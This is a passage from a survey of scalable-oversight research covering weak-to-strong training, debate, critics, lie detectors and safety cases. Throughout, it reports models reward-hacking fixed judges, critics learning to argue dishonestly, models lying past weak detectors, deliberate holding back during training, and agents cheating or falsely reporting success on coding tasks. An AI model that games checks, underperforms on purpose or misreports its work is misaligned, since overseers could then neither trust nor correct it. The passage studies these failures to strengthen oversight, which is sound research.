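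Chance on this scale can't explain a PGR of 0.97. But a search can also find a method that really works, but only on one dataset and one pair of models. Testing on fresh questions from the same dataset would reveal a lucky score, but not this kind of overfitting. The agents' test already included questions from different sources, but Wen and colleagues found that on mathematics and code, methods that exploited quirks of the data passed that part too. They recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on new ones.

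Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2023. They checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks. Holding out models and tasks matters especially for scalable oversight, because every PGR score requires correct answers. Developers can therefore search for a good method only on tasks that people can already grade, and can't check whether it works on tasks that people can't grade.

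Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured this kind of overfitting directly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in models, without using weak labels. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. The team could see its score on only one benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the distance on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

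When agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, their best method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of behaviour tested. The researchers caution that the winning scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of about 150 scores. They found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

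The follow-up also included a more successful trial on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated.

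### Teachers on unfamiliar data

A method can also fail because the teacher has to label data unlike the data it learned from. Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs, then used its labels for distorted photographs to train a stronger model. The stronger model performed worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. They then tested the same pair of models on less artificial changes, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

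| Data the teacher labelled | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, three weighted teachers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, as in its training | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs from new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

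The student with one teacher recovered about 60% of the gap on ordinary photographs, but about 2% on average on the three unfamiliar datasets.

Jeon and colleagues tested a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several weak teachers. The student first learns from examples on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weight it gives each teacher as training continues. Teachers' accuracy varied more on unfamiliar data, and the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one without seeing any correct labels. RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three unfamiliar datasets to 0.16, which still leaves most of the gap.

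RAVEN did better on a task closer to chatbot training, in which teachers trained on people's judgements of which replies were helpful had to judge which replies were harmless. PGR rose from 0.22 with one teacher to 0.59 with three. In most of these experiments, the teachers differed only in the random seeds used to train them, so it is unclear how well they represent people with different expertise. Weighting the teachers can't correct a mistake they all make.

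### Misleading backgrounds

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied the effect of misleading patterns in the data. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. It will then tend to misclassify photographs with an unusual background, such as a cow in a desert.

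They found that the student's advantage over its teacher tends to shrink when the share of these minority photographs differs between the teacher's training data and the data it labels. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, the student's error from misleading backgrounds is proportional to the square of that difference. Suppose minority photographs make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the final test. The teacher's error from backgrounds is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01, and the student's to (0.1 − 0.4)², or 0.09. The student is better at averaging out random errors in the labels, but if the background is distracting enough, it still ends up worse than its teacher, even with more labels from the same teacher.

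When the teacher's training data had very few minority photographs, giving the student a more balanced set reduced the student's advantage over the teacher. This is counterintuitive because in most machine learning, balancing the data is a standard way to stop a model from relying on the background. Here, though, the teacher also has to label the added minority photographs, and it is worst at those.

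Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student a second time on the examples it was most confident about, with a smaller penalty for confidently disagreeing with the teacher's label. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the minority photographs. When the teacher had seen few minority photographs, the method worked partly by discarding many of them. All the tests used image classifiers and trained only the final layer of each model, so the method may not carry over to language models.

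### Filtering the teacher's labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to remove incorrect labels before training the student. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest predicted reliability. They trained this network on exam questions with known answers, then used it to filter labels for other sets of multiple-choice questions. In five of eight comparisons, students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. They did better in one comparison and worse in two.

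On competition mathematics, filtering made less difference. A student that solved 18.9% of the problems before training reached 26.0% with unfiltered labels, 26.6% with filtered labels and 27.4% with correct labels. Unfiltered labels therefore gave most of the improvement that correct labels did, even though the teacher could solve only about 4% of the problems.

The filter worked when the questions changed but the format stayed the same. It became less reliable when the format changed too, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs correct answers to similar tasks, which developers may not have for the work they most need help supervising.

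## Models trained against the overseer that scores them

In reinforcement learning, the overseer scores the model's new answers at every step, so the model can learn which wrong answers the overseer accepts. The teacher in weak-to-strong training instead labels the data once, before the student learns from it.

### Why an accurate judge gets worse

A judge may do well on ordinary answers only because the wrong answers that would fool it are rare. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but written in a way that always convinces the judge. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary wrong ones, which makes it 89% accurate. A test of 100 answers would include about one of the convincing wrong ones.

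Suppose each round of training makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 89% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 91% | 79% |
| 40 | 47% | 95% | 42% |

The judge's standards stay the same during training, but the mix of answers changes. Early training removes the ordinary wrong answers, so the model improves. After that, convincing wrong answers gradually replace right ones because the judge rates the wrong ones slightly higher. A developer who saw only the judge's approval would think the model was still improving at round 40. To notice the problem, experimenters have to keep checking the judge against ground truth on the model's current answers.

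Reporting on their 2026 debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a single model trained on a model judge's verdicts learned to exploit that judge.

The evidence is less clear for human judges. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines the 2025 paper named in its title, which reported that training on human feedback taught models to mislead people. The reviewers attribute much of the evidence to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that such training gives models an incentive to mislead.

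### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

If a model trains against a flawed overseer and still behaves well, the protocol may be robust, or the model may not have found the flaw. A different model, or the same model with different training settings, might have found it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a harder test that rewarded a model both for pleasing a flawed overseer and for displeasing a better one, called the reference overseer.

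The simplest reward of this kind is

reward = *o* + *λ*(*o* − *r*)

where *o* is the flawed overseer's score, *r* is the reference overseer's score and *λ* is the strength of the adversarial incentive. When the two overseers agree, the second term is zero and the model gets the ordinary reward. If *λ* is 0.75, an answer that both overseers score at 4 earns 4, while an answer that the flawed overseer scores at 4 and the reference scores at 2 earns 5.5.

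The task came from the party game Codenames. The model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed by then.

The overseers were also short programs, so the experimenters could give them specific flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue. Without help, the overseer had to estimate the score itself. In consultancy, the model listed the words its clue was meant to pick out, and the overseer decided whether the guessing program would guess them all. In the critique protocol, a second model named bad words that the guessing program would guess too early, and the overseer only had to check those objections.

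| Overseer | Protocol | True score, ordinary reward | True score, adversarial reward | Overseer's accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | No help | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Negligent | Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Negligent | Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Biased | No help | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Biased | Consultancy | 2.76 | 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
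| Biased | Critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

With the negligent overseer, the three protocols produced similar true scores under the ordinary reward, between 2.70 and 2.95, but clearly different scores under the adversarial reward. Critiques remained effective because the critic pointed out bad words that the overseer would otherwise have ignored. They helped the biased overseer less, because it misjudged some words even when the critic pointed them out.

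The failures were also hard to detect from the overseer's estimates. In one set of runs with no help, where the overseer ignored only one bad word, a moderate adversarial incentive lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's estimate by only 0.05.

Success under adversarial training is stronger evidence than an ordinary successful run because the training searches for a failure, but its strength depends on how well the adversary searches. The experimenters also replaced the language model with a program that sampled clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward. When the negligent overseer used consultancy, the adversarial incentive cut this program's true score from 2.16 to 1.09, about as large a drop as when the overseer had no help. Consultancy had therefore looked fairly safe partly because the language model was a weak adversary. Critiques protected the negligent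 overseer even against the search program.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports one training run for each setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Objections in the game are also unusually easy to check because the overseer only has to compare two words. In mathematics or code, checking an objection can be as hard as checking the answer, and a false objection can sound as convincing as a true one.

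### Training a solver and a critic together

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could slow the judge's decline. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in school mathematics competitions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and solved about two-thirds of the problems itself.

In the one-turn version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The two-turn version added a critic, and the three-turn version let the solver reply. One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one run that trained on them directly to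 give an upper bound.

One-turn training led to the reward hacking described earlier. The solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The solver increasingly added text that was aimed at the judge and didn't help solve the problem. The judge itself never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

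With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The solvers' accuracy peaked at 72.6% in one-turn training, 74.7% in two-turn training and 77.3% when training on correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between one-turn training and training on correct answers, though this estimate is rough because the 77.3% comes from a single run.

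Comparing peak accuracy makes the one-turn version look better than it is, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may keep training long after it has started to fall. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider lasting accuracy more important than the one-turn version's two extra points at its peak.

A model's success at convincing the judge also carried over to new problems better than its success at mathematics did. With a fifth of the training data, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the gap was smaller for models that learned from the judge. One explanation is that a model may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few exploitable training examples could damage a model's behaviour far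 beyond those examples.

Early tests with the standard judge found no benefit from the third turn, the reply, but it helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Three-turn training kept this judge more accurate than two-turn training did, and one-turn training did worst. With three turns, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with two turns and the standard judge. The weaker judge's correlation with the truth started lower, but fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's had with two turns. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge declines may matter more than where it starts.

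### Critics that exploit the judge

Adding a critic gives the judge another source of misleading text. In early experiments with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words for their main results. They think debate training produces a critic that exploits the judge by default, and they acknowledge that a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

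Even with the limit, the critic stopped conceding that solutions were right. Its original instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on persuading the judge to reject them. Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about this, because after training they would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. They accept a critic that argues dishonestly as long as it makes the solver more careful.

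Concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) gives this view some support. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate and did better than a solver trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. But the critic learned to object to sound solutions, and in the longer version of the debate the judge became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more correct answers.

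A judge that becomes less accurate in this way can still give the solver a useful training signal. Suppose half of a solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is only about 63% accurate, but a right answer is still six times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every answer, the reward would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

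Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and tuned the debate prompts more carefully than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two experiments disagree about whether debate keeps the judge accurate, but both found that it improved the solver, so reporting only one of these measures would leave out part of the result.

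Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, which imitated training by selecting the solutions a judge rated highest, found that adding a critic could reverse a fall in accuracy, but that selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic must learn together. The results may differ because selecting among solutions to one problem can't reproduce a trick that a model gradually learns to use on every problem, and a fixed critic can't adapt to such a trick.

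The judge limits how much better criticism can achieve. When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from or changed its verdict too rarely.

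### Lie detectors in preference training

A lie detector gives the overseer evidence from the model's internal activations, whereas a critic gives the judge another argument to read. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, proposed using a lie detector to decide who reviews each answer. An expensive labeller who can usually recognise lies reviews the answers that the detector flags as deceptive, and a cheap labeller who is easily fooled reviews the rest. Developers then train the model on the resulting preferences.

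A model trained against a lie detector may learn to be honest, or it may learn to lie in ways that the detector misses. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) reports that accurate detectors produced mostly honest models, while poor detectors produced models that gave deceptive responses more than 80% of the time.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2026) tested whether the method still works on larger models. The study used pairs of truthful and deceptive replies and simulated both labellers. The cheap labeller preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a flagged lie about 12% of the time. The researchers also limited how far training could move the model from its starting point.

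When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was also clear with detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, but it was less reliable with weaker detectors and noisier in Qwen models.

Better detection only partly explains this encouraging trend. With the less accurate detectors, larger reward models learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies better than smaller ones did. The larger models offset this by lying less after the first stage of fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began, and the limit on further change kept them close to that starting point. A longer or more aggressive training run might weaken this protection.

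The method needed more checks by the expensive labeller when the detector's training data didn't match the model's. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on the same kind of conversations as the model wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest Qwen responses, while detectors trained on another dataset wrongly flagged between 43% and 67%. The labeller would have to check all of these. The increase was much smaller for Llama. Undetected deception stayed close to its previous level, so the mismatch mainly removed the reduction in labelling that made the method attractive.

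Detectors also performed poorly when their training examples came from other models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on text from other sources and set to catch nearly all lies flagged more than half of the model's truthful responses. Training the detector on the model's own responses reduced these false alarms.

All the lies in the study contradicted information in the conversation, so an overseer could have caught them by reading the text. It is harder to catch a model that is hiding something the overseer can't see. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But every detector that relied on the model's activations or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to deceive. The improvement with capability seen on prompted lies may therefore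 not hold for models that have learned to deceive. Detecting false statements also has a more basic limit because, as Anthropic points out, a model can conceal a lot without stating anything false.

### Adversaries that hold back

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so the overseer looks more robust than it is if the model never tries to fool it during a test. A model can also do badly on purpose to avoid learning a skill. When a model limits what it tries in order to influence its own training, researchers call this exploration hacking.

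Kenton and colleagues tested mildly uncooperative models. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward. When they told the critic to mislead the weaker judge, training did not correct this behaviour and the judge became less accurate, though the solver still improved about as much.

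Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied more persistent cases. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to accept false answers about health while still criticising false answers on other subjects. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly. They then tried to undo the habit with reinforcement learning, using simulated judges that differed in how likely they were to penalise the model for accepting a false health answer.

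The model always earned a reward of 1 for catching a lie. Accepting a lie earned nothing with a perfect judge, but 0.9 on average with a judge that penalised only 10% of these mistakes, which left the model little to gain from changing. The model stayed further behind a comparison model that had never learned to accept lies when the judge was weaker. Even with the perfect judge, it unlearned the habit slowly, catching 8% of health lies at the start and about 74% after 6,380 training steps, when it was still improving. The comparison model had levelled off near 90% long before.

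In another experiment, Brown and colleagues taught a Qwen model to answer every question wrongly, then trained two copies of it to debate. They prompted both debaters to keep giving wrong answers to health questions, which made up about 14% of the training questions. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on other subjects, and longer debates slowed the recovery further.

The judge usually penalised the debaters when they tried to answer badly, so they had not outwitted it. Brown and colleagues found instead that improvement on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health. Training on other subjects alone restored accuracy on health almost completely in debaters without the instruction, but barely helped those with it. When half of the training questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. This may explain why Kenton and colleagues overrode their instruction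 so easily, since it applied to every problem and every training example worked against it.

These adversaries show that a model can resist training without being clever, but they don't fully represent a model with its own reasons to hold back. The researchers had not trained the Llama model to reason about whether it was in a test. In the debate experiment, they knew which subject to add more of, whereas a developer who suspected a model of holding back would first have to find out where it was doing so.

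## From experiments on current models to claims about stronger ones

Most oversight experiments vary one condition and hold the others fixed. A critic that helps when the supervised model is cooperative and slightly stronger than the overseer may be useless or harmful when the model is adversarial and much stronger. Testing this would require varying the model's cooperativeness and the capability gap together.

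### Eight combinations

A crossed design tests every combination of the variables. The capability gap can be small or large, the overseer can come from the same developer or a different one, and the model can be cooperative or adversarial, which makes eight combinations. For each one, researchers would subtract the judge's accuracy with a baseline, such as open consultancy, from the judge's accuracy with the protocol. These hypothetical results show the effect of debate in percentage points.

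| Capability gap | Overseer's developer | Cooperative model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Same | +6 | +8 |
| Small | Different | +8 | +10 |
| Large | Same | +6 | −8 |
| Large | Different | +8 | −2 |

Debate adds 4.5 points on average, but with adversarial models, a mean gain of 9 points at the small capability gap becomes a loss of 5 at the large one. With cooperative models, the mean gain is 7 points at both gaps, so an experiment that used only cooperative models would suggest that the gap doesn't matter.

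Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. It is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (*D*large − *B*large) − (*D*small − *B*small)

*D* is the judge's accuracy with debate and *B* its accuracy with the baseline, each measured at a large or small gap. In the table, the interaction is −5 − 9 = −14 points for adversarial models and 7 − 7 = 0 for cooperative ones.

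Differences in accuracy between protocols can mislead if the accuracies themselves aren't reported. Suppose that switching to an adversarial model lowers accuracy from 75% to 55% under open consultancy and from 80% to 70% under debate. Debate's advantage grows from 5 points to 15, even though debate has become less reliable. An interaction between protocol and judge can also appear just because some judges start near the top of the scale. A protocol that multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by 1.5 raises one judge's accuracy from 50% to 60% but another's from 90% to only 93%.

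### How many judgments it takes

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time with the baseline, and researchers want to detect a rise to 80%. They conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, each arm of the experiment needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

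judgments. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With accuracies of 70% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 judgments per arm and 580 in all.

Detecting a 10-point difference between two such effects takes far more judgments, because researchers must estimate four accuracies, with and without debate at each gap, and the random error in all four adds up. Each of the four conditions needs about 580 judgments, for a total of 2,320. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

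The crossed design would divide those 2,320 judgments into 16 groups of 145, because each of the eight combinations needs a debate arm and a baseline arm. Researchers could still use all the judgments to test whether the gap matters, and use them again for the developer and for adversarial behaviour. In the table, however, the gap matters only when the model is adversarial, and detecting a 10-point difference of that kind would take about 9,300 judgments. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers, the participants' pay alone would come to about $163,000. Carro and colleagues, by comparison, collected 507 human judgments across all their conditions.

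Model judges are cheaper, and they can judge the same question under both protocols without remembering the first attempt. If debate corrects 15 verdicts in 100 and makes 5 wrong, accuracy rises by 10 points, and detecting the rise takes about 150 questions, or 300 judgments instead of 580. This reduction disappears if the verdicts under debate and the baseline are unrelated on the same question.

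### More questions or more pairings

These calculations assume a fixed pair of models. If a developer plans to use one particular judge with one particular model, testing that pair on more questions is the right way to reduce the uncertainty. But a claim that debate helps weak judges in general covers many pairs, so each pair counts as one observation, however many questions it is tested on.

Let *m* be the number of pairings and *q* the number of questions for each. If the true effect varies between pairings with a standard deviation of *τ*, and a single question adds random error with a standard deviation of *σ*, the uncertainty in the average effect is

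standard error = √(*τ*²/*m* + *σ*²/(*mq*))

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. Suppose *τ* is 8 points and *σ* is about 44 points, as in the example where debate corrects 15 wrong verdicts and makes 5 right ones wrong.

| Pairings | Questions per pairing | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |

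Ten times as many questions barely help, while spreading the original 1,000 across 20 pairings cuts the standard error by two-fifths.

A standard deviation of 8 points is realistic because Elasky and colleagues' five gains vary by roughly that much. If those five pairs were a random sample, the average gain among similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 18 points, even though three of the individual gains were clearly real. Researchers would need about a dozen small-gap pairs and a dozen large-gap pairs to detect a 10-point difference between the two groups, even if they measured every pair perfectly.

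Results from pairings that share a model are not independent. Fourteen models can form 196 pairings, but a judge that is unusually easy to mislead affects 14 of them, so the 196 results provide much less evidence than results from 196 pairs with no models in common.

Experiments can only test models that already exist. Extending a fitted capability curve to stronger models assumes that the trend continues, but a weak-to-strong method that worked on small models gave no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Results can also stop holding as models change. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

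### Adding theory to experiments

UK AISI's alignment team argued in its 2025 research agenda that experiments on current models "may be too weak" to establish safety by themselves. The team also thinks that mathematically verifying an entire AI system is probably unrealistic. It instead proposes proving that a training process produces an honest system if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity. The team calls such a proof an asymptotic guarantee. Researchers would then gather evidence that real training comes close to meeting the proof's conditions.

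The agenda describes three ways to test methods intended for future models. One is sandwiching, though the agenda warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually favourable to oversight methods and so hide the ways those methods fail. Another is to start from a theoretical argument that a method should keep working on harder tasks, then test the assumptions behind it. Researchers can test some of these assumptions on ordinary tasks with known answers.

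The remaining approach is adversarial. One team trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and methods within a limit on computing power. Another team applies the alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the experimenters measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. This gives stronger evidence than a prompted adversary, but only about the kinds of goal that the first team managed to instil.

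In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out where experiments would fit in a safety case, which sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

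The safety case makes four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
- Its error rate stays low in use, because debate continues to train it.
- The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Trial debates support one part of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues treat debate as a practical substitute for having human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. A proof would have to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as that full process, and experiments would have to show that the judges' verdicts are good enough. Random mistakes in those verdicts should average out over training, but a systematic bias would not.

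In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. Buhl and colleagues point out that judges who do well there may do badly on questions nobody can verify, may have unnoticed biases, and may still make too many systematic errors, since the acceptable number is unknown. A score of 85% on exam questions therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn to steer debates towards the other 15%, which the safety case needs to address.

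Experiments could also help with the first claim, which fails if the agent holds back during training. One suggested test freezes one debater and keeps training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest several other tests, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee against holding back, and call this a major gap.

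Whether a low average error rate makes sabotage unlikely depends partly on how the errors are distributed across runs. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1% would make one bad action per run on average. If sabotage requires ten bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given run is about one in ten million. But the agent would have the same average error rate over 100 runs if it made ten bad actions in each of ten runs and none in the other 90. UK AISI raises this worry in its agenda, noting that standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to make them. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to coordinate between runs, though copies of one model might still behave alike without communicating.

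Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and it covers only uses in which a few bad actions do little damage. They note that earlier debate experiments relied heavily on stories hidden from the judge and used simple protocols that didn't break arguments down very far. The proof they need concerns much deeper debates.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

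In the prime-counting example, Bob can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But debate can fail when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable amount of time.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 steps, all of which must be true for her argument to work. Exactly one step is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but the rules make him choose a step to attack. He picks the false one only 1% of the time, so Alice nearly always wins. This problem arose in experiments with human debaters that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020.

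One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check, but this gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge checks only a small part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps that advantage by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that claim further.

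In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. Those probabilities are compatible with one step being false, so Bob doesn't have to accept the conclusion. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reliably identify a step where 99% is too high or too low, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

But Bob could also answer a correct 100-step argument in this way. If Alice can't show that any particular step deserves a probability above 99%, her true conclusion fails too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. A chain in which every step must hold is unstable, while an argument based on many separate pieces of evidence can survive some doubt about each. For code, Alice might provide enough tests that the program probably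 works even if Bob doubts any single test.

With these rules, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover can always win if it finds a stable way to divide the problem into parts that it can solve. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent, even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated. The prover needs only one stable argument, but some questions may have none. Without one, debate may reject a true answer, but the guarantee against false answers still holds.

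An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem describes what the best players would do, but it doesn't establish that training will produce such players or that human judges will be accurate enough.

To test whether the theorem's conditions hold in practice, researchers could change Bob's probabilities by a few points and see how often the verdict changes. They could also write questions that lead to arguments with many steps and a flaw that is hard to find, which debates about short stories seldom produce. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose both debate and the new protocol, thinks the experiments since 2020 have been "too underpowered" to detect obfuscation. If he is right, the lack of obfuscation in their results is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Detecting it would require harder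 material as well as larger samples.

### When the evidence has shared errors

Irving also co-wrote a less optimistic paper about using AI for safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable generation of agents is safe. It argues that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent intends sabotage.

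The difficulty comes from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways, such as deciding how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to an ordinary one. Training on human approval tends to leave in place the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would never make and don't think to look for. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in safety research a false reassurance could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone corrects the error.

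The agents' mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose the agents conclude in each of ten papers that the next model is safe, and each paper has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all misleading is at least 5%. The combined assessment can therefore be far too confident even if the uncertainty given in each paper is correct.

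Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols don't solve this. Debate breaks a claim into steps that together imply the conclusion, and a judge checks one of them. A safety assessment, by contrast, has to combine many uncertain findings whose errors overlap in ways nobody fully knows. Checking pairs of papers for overlap may not be enough, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated. An agent could select a few key papers for people to read, but they would then have to trust its selection.

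The same reasoning applies to oversight experiments, many of which use exam questions, prompted adversaries and models from a handful of developers. Ten positive results from such experiments could all be wrong for the same reason, for example because prompting did not elicit the strongest attacks the models could make. One experiment that trained the adversary would add more evidence than ten more that prompted it.

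Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect research done by AI to contain more hidden errors than research done by humans, but have not measured the difference. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures don't measure how many subtler errors go unnoticed.

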